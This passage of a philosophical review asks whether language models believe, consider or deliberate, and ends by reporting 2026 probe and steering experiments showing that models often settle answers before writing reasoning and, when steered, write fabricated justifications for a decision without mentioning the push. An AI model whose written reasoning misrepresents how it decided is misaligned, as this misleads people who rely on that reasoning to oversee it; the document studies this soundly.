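The point about prompts is stronger. If a small change in a question produces a very different answer, it is hard to see all the answers as serving one goal. Goldstein and Levinstein call this instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. In reply, they suggest that each conversation may involve a separate agent with its own beliefs, or that the differences may come from a stable goal such as pleasing the user. Instability is also a problem for representationalists,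 since a state that doesn't reliably guide behaviour can hardly be a belief. But representationalists can study a model's internal states directly, which makes their question easier to answer than the interpretivist's.

### Testing whether beliefs are stable

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested how stable these apparent beliefs are. Their cases involved patients who might have kidney disease, players who might secretly be the werewolf in a party game, and social science experiments with uncertain results. They asked a model 16 questions about each of 500 cases in each area. Some questions were about how likely something was, and others called for a decision, such as whether to test the patient or accept a bet at certain odds.

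They then asked whether one number per case, z, could account for all 16 answers. They treated z as the model's degree of belief, from 0 to 1. For a yes-or-no decision, they assumed that

logit P(yes | z) = a + b · logit(z), where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)).

The values of a and b are fixed for each question, while z varies from case to case. If b is positive, the probability that the model answers yes rises with z and reaches 50% when logit(z) = −a/b. Smolin and Wilder estimated z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest.

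For highly capable models, the predictions ordered about 80 to 95% of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50% by chance. The predictions were much less accurate for less capable models. Using two numbers per case instead of one made no detectable improvement. Weaker models were often more reluctant to act when the same choice was presented as a bet, but this effect largely disappeared in the strongest models. For the best models, the answer to a single direct question about probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

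This greatly weakens the objection from instability, at least for the strongest models and for beliefs of this kind. An interpretivist could reasonably conclude that the models have such beliefs. But the tests involved single decisions, so they give little evidence about whether a model keeps the same goals through a long task. Smolin and Wilder also accept that someone who thinks belief requires more than predictable behaviour could grant every result and still deny that the models believe anything.

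One experiment also found some support for the idea that beliefs belong to a particular conversation. Two models each wrote several separate pieces of reasoning about the same case, and were asked for a probability several times after each piece. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which piece of reasoning came before, so two runs of the same model can disagree about the same patient.

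### Observation and caution

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, start from ordinary observations instead of a theory of belief. One is that when someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers it. They add that answering a question takes knowledge, knowledge involves belief, and action involves intention, and conclude that ChatGPT has the full range of beliefs, desires and intentions.

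*Are Language Models Rational?* (2024) challenges the step from knowledge to belief. It accepts that knowledge is a kind of belief, but points out that belief requires an internal state of believing as well as carrying information. An encyclopedia carries the information that Paris is the capital of France without believing it. Cappelen and Dever can answer that an encyclopedia doesn't respond to questions, but that answer depends heavily on whether the model's response involves understanding.

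Cappelen and Dever start from the claim that people who say ChatGPT understands a question mean it literally. Searle would reject this, because he thinks we say it in the way we say that a door knows when to open. Cappelen and Dever argue that people who speak loosely take it back when pressed. Someone who says at 2:58 that it is three o'clock will correct herself, and a shop owner will readily admit that her door doesn't really know anything. They think that people who say ChatGPT understands don't retract it. They also deny that such talk is make-believe, unlike Mallory (2023), who holds in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* that a chatbot's outputs are literally meaningless but have meaning within a fiction. Even if Cappelen and Dever are right about what speakers mean, the speakers could be mistaken, just as people were when they said, and literally meant, that the sun went round the earth.

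They are more persuasive when they criticize a common sceptical argument, which moves from the claim that a language model predicts text to the claim that it just predicts text. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, just as Michael Jordan's being a basketball player doesn't mean that he is just a basketball player. A sceptic could add that prediction explains everything a model does, but she would have to show this without assuming that the model doesn't understand.

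One chapter addresses arguments that models can't think because they lack something, such as a body or original intentionality. It usually replies that models have the missing thing or that thinking doesn't require it, and it advises readers to ignore the Chinese Room. This advice fits the chapter's method, which gives observations of real systems more weight than theories. But anyone who ignores the room has already decided that good answers are strong evidence of understanding, which Searle disputes.

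In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), the AI researcher Murray Shanahan warned that words such as "knows" and "believes" encourage people to see models as more human-like than they are, and advised readers to remember how the systems work. Many took him to be denying that models have beliefs. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he explained that he had not meant to take a metaphysical position on belief or to support dismissive views of what models can do.

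Shanahan's concern is that "belief" is best suited to explaining creatures that find things out about the world and change their behaviour accordingly. A simple chatbot can't check whether a pot is full of water. He thinks the need for caution gradually lessens as systems gain images and other contact with the world. If a model could open the laboratory's records, find that the three samples were still sealed and correct its summary, it would be much closer to the cases we normally use the word for.

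*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends a position between these. It holds that when people ordinarily attribute a state to models, we have some reason to accept the attribution, though other evidence can defeat that reason. This position covers states that we can understand in undemanding terms, such as knowledge, belief and desire. The paper urges greater caution about claims that a model is conscious.

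### Quasi-beliefs

Chalmers offers a way to use these words without settling the dispute. He notes in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that most philosophers don't think being interpretable as having a belief is enough to have one (quoted in Congdon, *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, 2025). So he keeps the interpretivist's definition but calls what it defines a quasi-belief. A system has a quasi-belief that p if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a system that believes p. He defines quasi-desires similarly.

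Chalmers leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs. The abstract of his *Selfridge Lecture* at Lehigh University describes language models as "at least" quasi-agents. Quasi-beliefs are beliefs if interpretivists are right, but a model's quasi-beliefs are as-if beliefs if Searle is right. Either way, a model that quasi-believes that the report is inconsistent, and quasi-desires to be helpful, will tend to point out the inconsistency.

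Chalmers admits that even simple machines can have quasi-beliefs. A Roomba vacuum cleaner with a map has them about the shape of the apartment. Congdon objects that such a broad category misses what is interesting about language models, and that a single instruction to play a villain can reverse a model's quasi-beliefs. Chalmers replies to worries of this kind that a model with a consistent core can still be interpreted as having quasi-beliefs, though it may have none on matters where it is inconsistent. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that capable models have such a core. Actors' lines don't always match their beliefs, so what a model says while playing a villain is weak evidence of its quasi-beliefs.

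Chalmers also asks what has the quasi-beliefs, and he settles on the thread, a series of runs in which each run receives the conversation history from the one before. He rejects the weights because they are only numbers until a computer runs them, and he rejects any particular machine because a conversation can move between machines. He also rejects a single virtual copy of the model running across several machines, because the company can switch models during a conversation and the user will still be talking to the same thing.

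A thread can be real without being a single piece of hardware. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* repeats Chalmers's comparison with a shopping cart on Amazon's website, which many computers around the world maintain. Congdon doubts that threads have much unity, since two different models could alternate tokens and the text would probably still be coherent. Chalmers can accept this because he allows the model to change. But if the second model took over after the first had registered the conflict in the report, it would receive only what the first had written and would have to work out the rest itself.

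### Lookup tables and simple devices

Block's machine, which finds its replies in an enormous list that programmers wrote in advance, is a hard case for interpretivism. Block used it to defend what he called psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. He was arguing against the theory that a system is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to whatever anyone might say to it. Because that theory covers even questions that nobody asks, it avoids the objection that ruled out a wall running a word processor, but the lookup machine still satisfies it.

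If a judge typed in the laboratory's report, the machine could reply that two of the report's statements conflict without having compared them, and it would answer follow-up questions correctly. It would be far simpler to predict the machine's replies by attributing beliefs to it than by reading the list, so interpretivism seems to imply that it has beliefs. Functionalism and representationalism don't imply this, because nothing in the machine plays the role of a belief or represents the conflict.

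Block's view doesn't require machines to think as we do. He imagines friendly Martians who behave just like us but whose minds work on different principles, and he says it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. In his view, the lookup machine isn't intelligent because its programmers did all the thinking before the conversation began.

An interpretivist could accept that the machine has beliefs. Michael Dummett, whom Block quotes, would attribute knowledge of a language to a robot that behaved like a speaker, whatever its internal mechanism. In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Hanoch Ben-Yami argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. He compares the machine to a man who courts someone by reciting poetry that another man whispers to him. The listener learns about the whisperer's mind, as the judge learns about the programmers'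 minds. But we know the man is only reciting because we know where his words come from, so Ben-Yami's argument seems to need facts beyond the behaviour itself.

The interpretivist's best answer may be to add a requirement about inner organisation, though this would move her closer to functionalism. She could also limit her theory to systems that could exist, which would exclude the lookup machine. In either case, the machine is a reason to examine how language models work internally, but no reason to doubt that they have beliefs, because they are far too small to store a reply to every possible conversation.

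As DeVita argues in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, interpretivism may also attribute beliefs to things too simple to have any. Dennett's own examples are open to this objection. He describes a thermostat that "comes to believe" the room is warm enough, apple trees that are cautious about concluding that spring has come, and an electrician who explained that lightning wants to find the best way to the ground.

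According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), interpretivists such as Dennett hold that being interpretable is enough for belief only when the interpretation explains a system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. Dennett's example was a lectern, which we could describe as wanting to stay at the centre of the civilised world and believing that it is already there. The description fits, but we learn nothing from it. A thermostat is only a slightly better candidate, since anyone who knows its setting can predict its behaviour without mentioning beliefs. ELIZA, the program that imitated a psychotherapist, seemed to want to hear about people's fathers, but it was only responding to the word "father", as anyone who tested it could soon discover. No comparably simple description of a language model's design predicts what the model will say about a new report.

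The interpretivist answer doesn't give an exact point at which a system becomes complex enough to have beliefs. But Searle himself said that borderline cases of understanding don't matter as long as there are clear ones, and an interpretivist can say the same about belief.

The table applies each account to the sentence "the model believes that the report is inconsistent".

| Account | What would make the sentence literally true | Whether it is true |
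|---|---|---|
| Searle | A state with original intentionality, which no program can supply by itself | False of a system that merely runs a program; acceptable as an as-if description |
| Interpretivism | The belief explains the model's behaviour in many situations, and better than its design does | True if the model treats the report as inconsistent in its other answers and decisions too |
| Functionalism | A state that the two statements cause and that combines with other states to produce suitable behaviour | Depends on the causes and effects of the model's internal states |
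| Representationalism | An internal state that represents the inconsistency and reliably guides what the model does | Goldstein and Levinstein accept that models have representations but leave open whether these guide action reliably enough |
| Cappelen and Dever | The model knows that the statements conflict, and therefore believes it | True if the model has understood the report and correctly pointed out the conflict |
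| Shanahan | No metaphysical test | Use "believes" with caution, but with less if the model can check the facts and respond to what it finds |
| Chalmers | Left open | The conversation's thread has a quasi-belief if its behaviour fits the belief; this may or may not be a belief |

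## What considering and deliberating require

People can believe things they have never thought about. Boghossian (2019), in *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility*, gives the example that Bach didn't write his compositions on watermelon rinds. Some philosophers think you believed this before you read it, and others disagree, but nobody would say that you had considered it. Saying that someone considered something goes further than saying they believe it, because considering is an event. If the model considered the contradiction in the laboratory's report, it did so between receiving the report and finishing its reply.

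In another respect "considered" claims less. A detective can consider whether the butler did it and decide that he didn't.

### Active and inactive attitudes

Philosophers call beliefs, desires and similar states propositional attitudes because each is an attitude to a proposition, such as that it is hot outside. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes dispositional attitudes, which are usually inactive but can become active, from occurrent ones, which are active at a given time. He believes that Paris is the capital of France even when asleep, so that belief is dispositional. When he actively judges that France has won more medals than Australia, the judgement is occurrent. In a neural network, he says, the weights would encode dispositional attitudes and the activations would encode occurrent ones.

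Training fixed the model's weights before the model received the laboratory's report, so the weights can't store the fact that this report contradicts itself, though they may store the fact that twelve minus three is nine. If the model registered the contradiction at all, it did so in its activations.

Finding the right concepts in the activations isn't enough. Chalmers points out that a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active might represent "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". It might judge either proposition to be true, suppose it for the sake of argument, or have it as a goal. Similarly, "twelve", "three" and "samples" could all be active while a model reads a consistent report.

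Chalmers defines an occurrent state as an active one, whether or not it is conscious. He treats detecting conscious states as a separate and harder project. He also proposes a broader class of "generalized" attitudes that don't require a mind, so even a thermostat can have a goal. Boghossian, by contrast, describes standing beliefs as those outside "occurrent consciousness", which suggests that active beliefs are conscious. Experiments on activations can reveal occurrent states in Chalmers's sense, but nobody knows how to test a network for conscious ones.

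### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

Noticing a contradiction requires getting from two statements to a conclusion about them, which looks like an inference. Paul Boghossian, in *What is inference?* (2012), describes waking up, remembering that it rained last night and concluding that the streets are wet. The step is quick, but he counts it as a conscious and voluntary action. He holds that anyone who infers must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion because of that. Philosophers call this the taking condition.

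Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, supports the condition with the case of a depressed man who, whenever he thinks "I am having so much fun", then thinks about how much suffering there is in the world. The content of the first thought causes the second, but he hasn't inferred one from the other. Boghossian doesn't see how to distinguish inference from this kind of association unless inference requires the thinker to take one thing to support another.

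Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) raises a problem for the condition. The tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other (A), and that two sides of a triangle are equal to the same thing (B). Before it will accept that the two sides are equal to each other (Z), it asks Achilles to add the premise that if A and B are true, Z must be true (C). The tortoise accepts C and then asks for the premise that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true (D), and months later Achilles is still writing down premises.

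If taking A and B to support Z is just one more belief, the thinker needs another inference to get from that belief to Z, and so another taking. Boghossian also sees a regress in how she reaches the taking. He answers that it simply strikes her, without inference, that the premises support the conclusion. To explain how the taking then leads her to the conclusion, he compares her to a tennis player who intends to play a backhand if the ball comes to his left and a forehand if it comes to his right. The player acts on this general intention without reasoning from it.

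The tennis example stops the regress, but it also makes the condition easier for a machine to meet. Suppose a network has a mechanism that enters a "conflict" state whenever it receives two incompatible figures. Like the player's intention, the mechanism applies something general to a particular case without further reasoning. It may not experience being struck by the conflict, but Boghossian allows the taking to be tacit, much as someone who has used an iPhone for months follows the rules for unlocking it while thinking about something else. So the taking need not be conscious, although he describes the thinker as aware of her premises and conclusion.

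Boghossian excludes machines for a different reason. He is interested in inference that we can hold a thinker responsible for doing badly, which requires that she could have done otherwise. When a machine goes wrong, we blame its designers or users. But he accepts that "content-sensitive" transitions between states may account for what people call inference in machines. A model could therefore register a contradiction through such a transition, even if it made no sense to blame it for missing one.

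Other philosophers, including Crispin Wright (2012), reject the taking condition even for people. Declan Smithies argues in *Inference Without the Taking Condition* that it can't explain all the knowledge we ordinarily think we gain by inference, and that we can understand inference without it.

### Whether models only associate

Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, distinguish inference from association by what can change each of them. Information doesn't break an association, so someone who vomits after eating lutefisk may feel sick whenever she smells it, even after she learns that the dish was poisoned. She can lose the association through extinction, if she keeps meeting the smell without the sickness, or through counterconditioning, which attaches the opposite value to it. Gottlieb and colleagues argue that further training on text works on a language model like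 extinction, and that training on people's ratings works like counterconditioning. Assuming that thinking can be entirely nonconscious, they conclude that if models think at all, they probably only associate.

But a user can also give a model a reason. If she explains that another laboratory X-rayed the three samples through their seals, and that this counted as testing them, the model may withdraw its objection. Gottlieb and colleagues deny that this change is rational. They argue that a model's beliefs are plausibly in its weights, which stay fixed during a conversation, so the model can't come to believe what the user has told it, and nobody can act for a reason they don't believe.

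Gottlieb and colleagues cite Chalmers for the claim about weights, but he places occurrent judgements in the activations, which change with every token. A person who reads two figures, objects to them and forgets both a minute later still objected for a reason. So fixed weights don't prevent a model from responding to reasons. Gottlieb and colleagues are right, though, that the attention mechanism doesn't show that a model infers. They point out that attention is rational only when an inference controls it, so we would have to know whether the model was inferring before we could call its attention rational.

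### Open options

A model that has registered the contradiction could point it out, use nine instead of twelve without comment, or repeat the figure of twelve. Deliberation concerns choices like this. Caruso (2020), in *On the Compatibility of Rational Deliberation and Determinism*, adopts Derk Pereboom's definition of deliberation as an active mental process aimed at working out which of several incompatible things to do. On this definition, deliberation can include weighing reasons but doesn't have to.

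Someone who says that a model deliberated before it answered usually means that the answer depended on the weighing, which Pereboom's definition doesn't require. A manager might interview three candidates and sincerely try to choose between them when she had already made up her mind on reading their CVs. She deliberates by Pereboom's definition, but the interviews don't affect her choice.

Philosophers disagree about whether the options must really be open. According to *Closing the door on the belief in ability thesis*, some think deliberation commits us to believing in a kind of free will that determinism would rule out, while others think it requires only that we don't yet know what we will do. Caruso takes the second view. He believes earlier causes determine all his actions, yet he deliberated one morning about what to wear because he wasn't certain which shirt he would pick.

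Deliberating requires more than uncertainty about what one will do. Peter van Inwagen imagined a man in a room with two doors. The man knows that one is locked, but not which. He doesn't know which door he will leave by, but he can't deliberate about it, because his decision might have no effect. Pereboom therefore adds that a rational deliberator must believe she would normally do whatever she judged best.

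These conditions don't include consciousness, and a language model doesn't fail them just because its software is deterministic. It also doesn't matter if a researcher can predict the answer. Caruso would still be choosing his shirt even if his wife knew which one he would pick. But if a model's answer is already settled before it starts its written reasoning, and nothing in that reasoning could change it, the model fails the conditions, as the manager with the CVs does.

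### Do models reason at all?

Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, argues that standard definitions of reasoning don't fit what language models compute. He summarizes these definitions as thinking about something logically and systematically to reach a conclusion. A language model, he says, is a Markov kernel, a function that assigns to each text a set of probabilities for the next token. These probabilities depend only on the text in the model's limited context window. Training makes them match the probabilities in a collection of text, and nothing in the training enforces logic.

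Højer proposes two measures of how closely a model follows logic anyway. If t rewrites a text without changing its logic, for example by replacing "twelve" with "a dozen", the probabilities should hardly change:

V(κ(· | x), κ(· | t(x))) ≤ ε

Here V is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of tokens. And if y follows from x by some rule of logic, the model should almost always produce y:

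κ(y | x) ≥ 1 − δ

The smaller ε and δ are, the more logical the model looks. Højer thinks even a model with very small ε and δ would only be reproducing regularities in its training data.

The second measure makes sense only when a question calls for one particular conclusion, because many conclusions follow from the laboratory's report and a model can't give each of them a probability close to 1.

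His main argument has a larger problem. Suppose an engineer writes a program that reads the same window of text, runs a theorem prover on it and prints the next token of the result. This program is also a Markov kernel, yet it applies logic explicitly. Calling a language model a Markov kernel therefore doesn't establish how it computes the probabilities from the text.

The lack of a guarantee doesn't settle the matter either, because people have none. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) describes Peter Wason's finding that people often fail to apply a rule stated in abstract terms but succeed when an equivalent rule concerns a familiar social situation. We don't conclude from this that people never reason. Højer also cites models' failures on simple problems, but AI systems have since proved famous conjectures, so these failures are weak evidence about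 current models.

A functional definition of reasoning specifies what reasoning does, without requiring that the reasoner be conscious. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) starts from inference as the use of a rule to connect premises to a conclusion, and calls the series of steps by which a network turns its input into its output "reasoning". That is too broad, since it would include a network that only labels photographs of cats. A better definition would require that states carrying the premises produce a state carrying the conclusion, and that relevantly different premises would have produced a different conclusion. Researchers can investigate whether a language model does this.

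Højer is right that many researchers now call a text "reasoning" because of its format. He cites a finding that even nonsensical written reasoning improves models' performance on some tasks. But *Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) found that the content of the reasoning changes a model's internal representations more than the extra computation does. Højer's preferred word, "inference", is no clearer. In statistics it means generalising from a sample, in machine learning it often means running a trained model, and Boghossian uses it for something machines don't do.

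### Five claims about one reply

When the model writes, "These two statements conflict. Which is right?", someone who says that it considered the contradiction might be making any of these claims, each of which says more about what lies behind the reply than the one before:

1. The reply mentions the conflict.
2. An internal state of the model carried the information that the statements conflict.
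3. That state affected the reply.
4. Other reasons would have led to another reply.
5. The model grasped what the statements mean.

Anyone can check the first claim by reading the reply, as long as the claim specifies which statements it is about, but a lookup table could have produced the same words.

To find out whether a state carried the information, researchers need a probe and carefully chosen reports. They might compare the original with a report in which the laboratory tested all twelve samples and never opened three spare boxes. Both reports contain "all twelve" and "never opened three", so a probe that reacted only to those words would not distinguish them. Chalmers describes a method by Feng and colleagues that uses one probe to find names in a model's activations, another to find countries, and a third to match names with countries, to recover a proposition such as "Greg lives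 in Italy". A similar method might recover what the laboratory never opened.

If the probe fails, the model may still encode the information in a form nobody has thought of. The claim becomes doubtful if several kinds of probe fail at every layer and the model's replies don't distinguish the two reports either. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) argues that models can assert something in one context and deny it in another without registering the conflict. It relies on tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models. A model that contradicts itself across two conversations may also still detect a contradiction when both statements appear in the same conversation.

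To show that the state affected the reply, researchers have to intervene in the model. The philosopher Christian List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, gives two conditions for a mental state to make the difference to an action. The person wouldn't have acted without the state, and with it she would also have acted in other similar circumstances. For example, a person's intention to vote "yes" explains why she raises her arm because it meets both conditions. Researchers can test the first condition by steering the model away from the "conflict" state. To test the second, they would copy the state into a run on the report about spare boxes and see whether an objection appears. If steering doesn't remove the objection and copying doesn't create one, that state probably didn't produce the reply, though another copy of the information might have.

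This is enough for "considered" in the functional sense, and it may be more than enough, because a person can consider an objection and dismiss it without changing her answer. Similarly, a model asked for a one-line summary might register the conflict and leave it out. Researchers could then test whether the same state would have affected its answer to "Is anything wrong with this report?" The model also doesn't have to write out its reasoning, since List allows consideration to be anything from slow and deliberate to fast and instinctive.

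Researchers could test whether different reasons would have led to a different reply by changing the reasons. They could add the sentence about X-rays, which removes the contradiction, or a note that "twelve" is a misprint for "nine", which tells the model which figure to use. They could also add that the laboratory has repainted its corridor, which should change nothing. A model that objects every time isn't responding to reasons, and neither is one that drops its objection because of the paint. A model doesn't have to get every case right, though. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that imperfect responsiveness to reasons is enough, and that current models arguably already have it.

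Even a model that passes these tests might have responded to the reasons while reading the report and then written reasoning that had no effect on its answer. To establish that it deliberated in that reasoning, researchers also have to change the weighing of reasons in the text and see whether the answer changes. A useful control is to replace the reasoning with unrelated text of the same length. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) used such a control and found that thinking about what was at stake changed two models' choices more than an unrelated task did.

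The evidence needed to show that the model understood the statements depends on one's theory of meaning. A functionalist would count it as evidence of understanding if the model recalculated the failure rate from nine samples, suggested opening the other three, and explained why an unopened sample usually can't count as tested. A functionalist would count it as evidence against understanding if the model could say that the statements conflict but got all the consequences wrong. Searle would not accept even the correct responses as showing that the model understood.

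Searle's argument is aimed only at this last claim. If the man in the room worked through the model's arithmetic by hand, the first four claims could be true of his written calculations and his reply, but he still wouldn't know that any of it was about samples.

Searle could accept this, but he would say that "the room took the conflict into account" is only an as-if description, like "the door knows when to open". List answers this kind of objection by pointing out that we can describe a person as a collection of neurons and still truly say that she voted for a reason. He thinks that if we need to describe an AI system as an agent to explain what it does, that is evidence that it is one. Searle would still deny that a useful description gives a machine original intentionality.

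## Experiments on whether a model decides before it writes its reasoning

A reasoning model might settle on an answer while processing the question, then write several pages weighing the options as if the answer were still open, like a manager who chooses from the CVs before holding the interviews. Researchers call this performative reasoning. The text might look the same whether or not the model had already settled on an answer, so in 2026 several groups used probes and steering to compare what a model had written at each point with the information about the answer already in its activations.

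### Easy questions and hard ones

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two large reasoning models with public weights, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. They used multiple-choice questions with four options from two collections. MMLU covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, which usually take several steps to answer. At many points in the written reasoning, they tried to predict which option the model would finally choose, using three methods:

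- A probe predicted the choice from the model's activations up to that point.
- Forced answering cut the reasoning short, made the model answer at once, and recorded the probability it gave to each option.
- A second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and either named the option the first model was heading for or said that it couldn't tell.

An ordinary linear probe, which uses the activations from one token at a time, predicted R1's MMLU answers correctly only 32% of the time, when guessing would give about 25%. The researchers therefore used an attention probe, which learns which earlier tokens matter and combines their activations. It was right 88% of the time, averaged over all positions. A probe this flexible might work out the answer itself, so the researchers trained another on random answers, and it did no better than chance. This is a weak control, because no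 probe could learn a model's real answers from random ones. Forced answering is better evidence, since it needs no probe and gave similar results.

On MMLU, the probe and forced answering predicted the final choice well from the start of the reasoning, but the reader of the text could do so only later. On GPQA, all three methods started near chance and improved at similar rates.

The researchers measured this contrast by comparing how fast the methods improved. Let t run from 0 at the start of the reasoning to 1 at the end, and let A(t) be a method's accuracy at that point. The performativity measure is the average over the reasoning of

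|slope of A_probe(t) − slope of A_reader(t)|.

Suppose the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 85% to 95%, while the reader's rises from 35% to 95%. The slopes are 0.10 and 0.60, so the measure is 0.50. The reader is learning a great deal from the text that was already in the activations. If both methods rose from 30% to 90%, the measure would be 0.

For R1, the measure was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. With forced answering in place of the probe, the figures were 0.505 and 0.010. The gap was smaller for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA, so a good deal of its reasoning was performative by this measure even on hard questions.

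A value near zero means only that the text and the activations became informative at the same rate, which doesn't prove that the written reasoning produced the answer. The measure would be zero even if the probe stayed ahead of the reader by a constant amount, so that the activations always revealed more than the text.

Difficulty also depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues repeated the MMLU test on smaller models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, that had been trained to imitate R1. Early in the reasoning, probes predicted the smaller models' answers less accurately than R1's. A smaller model may have to work out an answer that R1 can recall from memory.

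Two of R1's MMLU responses show the difference. One question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe gave option B over 90% probability before the reasoning began, and its confidence didn't change while the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The other question asked what a line of code would print in Python 3. The probe favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as the model discussed the options. At the 38th step, the model wrote about how the two versions differ. The text and the probe's prediction then both switched to another answer.

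The reader of the text also marked where the reasoning changed course by backtracking, having a sudden realisation or reconsidering an earlier step. Boppana and colleagues classed 215 of 522 R1 responses as highly confident because the probe gave the final answer at least 90% probability throughout. These responses changed course about 2 times per 100 steps, compared with 4.5 in the others. Backtracking alone was rare in both groups, though three times as common in the less confident one. These counts support a weaker claim than the one in the abstract, which says that such changes occur almost exclusively in responses with large internal shifts of belief. Changes of course are a sign of real uncertainty, but a model can also write "wait, let me reconsider" when the probe finds little uncertainty.

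It is even less clear whether the written and internal changes happen together. In R1's MMLU responses, reconsiderations were about twice as common in the ten steps after a large shift in the probe's prediction as in other stretches, but this pattern did not appear on GPQA. In GPT-OSS, the written change tended to come before the internal one, and the results depended heavily on how many steps apart the two could be and still count as close together. We therefore can't yet say whether "wait" usually reflects a change that has already happened inside the model, helps cause one, or does neither.

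### Refusing or complying

A model may also have to decide whether to do what a user asks. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) gave harmful and harmless requests to four open models with about 7 to 20 billion parameters. They trained a linear probe on the activations at the first token of the reasoning to predict whether the model would finally refuse or comply.

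AUROC measures the probe's success as the probability that it gives a randomly chosen refusal a higher score than a randomly chosen compliance. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The probe scored between 0.84 and 0.95 across the four models. A similar classifier that saw only the first word of the reasoning did little better than guessing, so the information was in the activations and not in the word.

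To find out how soon the outcome became fixed, the researchers generated eight pieces of reasoning for each request and cut each one after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length. From each cut they drew eight final responses. If q is the share of those responses that refuse, the variance is 4q(1 − q):

- For q = 0.5, it is 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.
- For q = 0.875, it is 4 × 0.875 × 0.125 = 0.4375.
- For q = 0.95, it is 4 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.19.

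The variance is highest when refusal and compliance are equally likely, and it falls to 0 when all the responses agree. Seven refusals out of eight give q = 0.875. A fair coin's expected score in this test is also 0.875, by coincidence. It is 1 − 1/8 rather than 1 because eight tosses often split unevenly by chance.

The variance averaged below 0.2 for all four models when only a fifth of the reasoning was in place. That suggests that most outcomes were nearly fixed by then, but the average can hide exceptions. It would be about 0.2 if every request had q = 0.95, or if one request in five had q = 0.5 and the rest were completely settled. The variance also compares only responses from the same cut. If the refusal rate were 5% at one cut and 95% at a later one, the variance would be 0.19 at both, even though the likely outcome had reversed.

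Ri and colleagues' other test can detect such reversals. They used three other language models to label each sentence of the reasoning as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. Between 15% and 34% of the pieces of reasoning contained at least one swing from one side to the other. For each swing, the researchers drew 100 final responses from the reasoning just before it and 100 from the reasoning just after it. They called the outcome locked if at least 95% of the responses drawn from before the swing agreed.

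About 74% of the swings occurred when the outcome was already locked. For example, a model might write "But this could be dangerous" when it would comply at least 95 times out of 100 if it stopped reasoning there. Depending on the model, 71% to 92% of swings had no statistically significant effect on the outcome. Some of these may have had a small effect, since a change from 50 to 60 refusals out of 100 wouldn't count as significant. Of the swings with a significant effect, 87% to 98% moved the outcome in the direction the text suggested. So these models sometimes deliberated in their written reasoning, but much less often than the text implied.

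Adding written reasoning also changed a model's usual response in 3% to 30% of cases, depending on the model and the kind of request.

### Steering a decision

The studies of R1 and of refusals read decisions from activations without changing the activations. In *Therefore I am. I Think.*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) read decisions from activations and also changed the activations. They studied whether a model would call a tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. Their main experiments used two small open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, and two sets of test cases, When2Call and BFCL.

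A linear probe predicted the decision before the model had written any reasoning, with an AUROC above 0.9 in all four combinations of model and test set and above 0.95 in three. The probe's accuracy fell early in the reasoning but was almost perfect by the end. Its early and late predictions agreed in over 80% of cases. In the remaining cases, either the early probe was wrong or the decision changed while the model was writing.

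To steer the decision, the researchers took the model's average activations before the reasoning in cases where it used a tool, and subtracted the average for cases where it didn't. They added this difference to the activations to push the model towards using a tool, or subtracted it to push the model away. The table shows how often the decision changed at the strongest setting. Each figure is based on 100 cases.

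| Model and test set | Pushed away from using a tool | Pushed towards using a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

As a control, they steered the model with a vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task, which changed 0% of the decisions. The effect therefore depended on the vector's direction and not only on its size, although a single unrelated vector is a limited control.

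In one case, a user wrote "play baby Shark", and the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B wrote that the tool couldn't play music and told the user so. The probe had given a 16% probability that the model would use the tool. When the researchers steered it towards using the tool, the model again wrote that the request was about playing music, not volume. It then suggested that the user might be asking to play the song through the volume function, and set the volume to 100.

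The push changed the decision, and the written reasoning gave a bad argument for the new decision without mentioning the push. This was common. Two other language models classified how the reasoning had changed in each case. Their classifications agreed on 58 of the When2Call cases in which Qwen3-4B switched to using a tool, and both labeled 53 of those as cases where Qwen3-4B had invented facts or intentions to support its choice.

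Other decisions stayed the same despite the push. On When2Call, GLM-Z1-9B still used a tool in 89 of the 100 cases where the researchers pushed it not to. Sometimes a model wrote far more than usual and then made the same decision as before.

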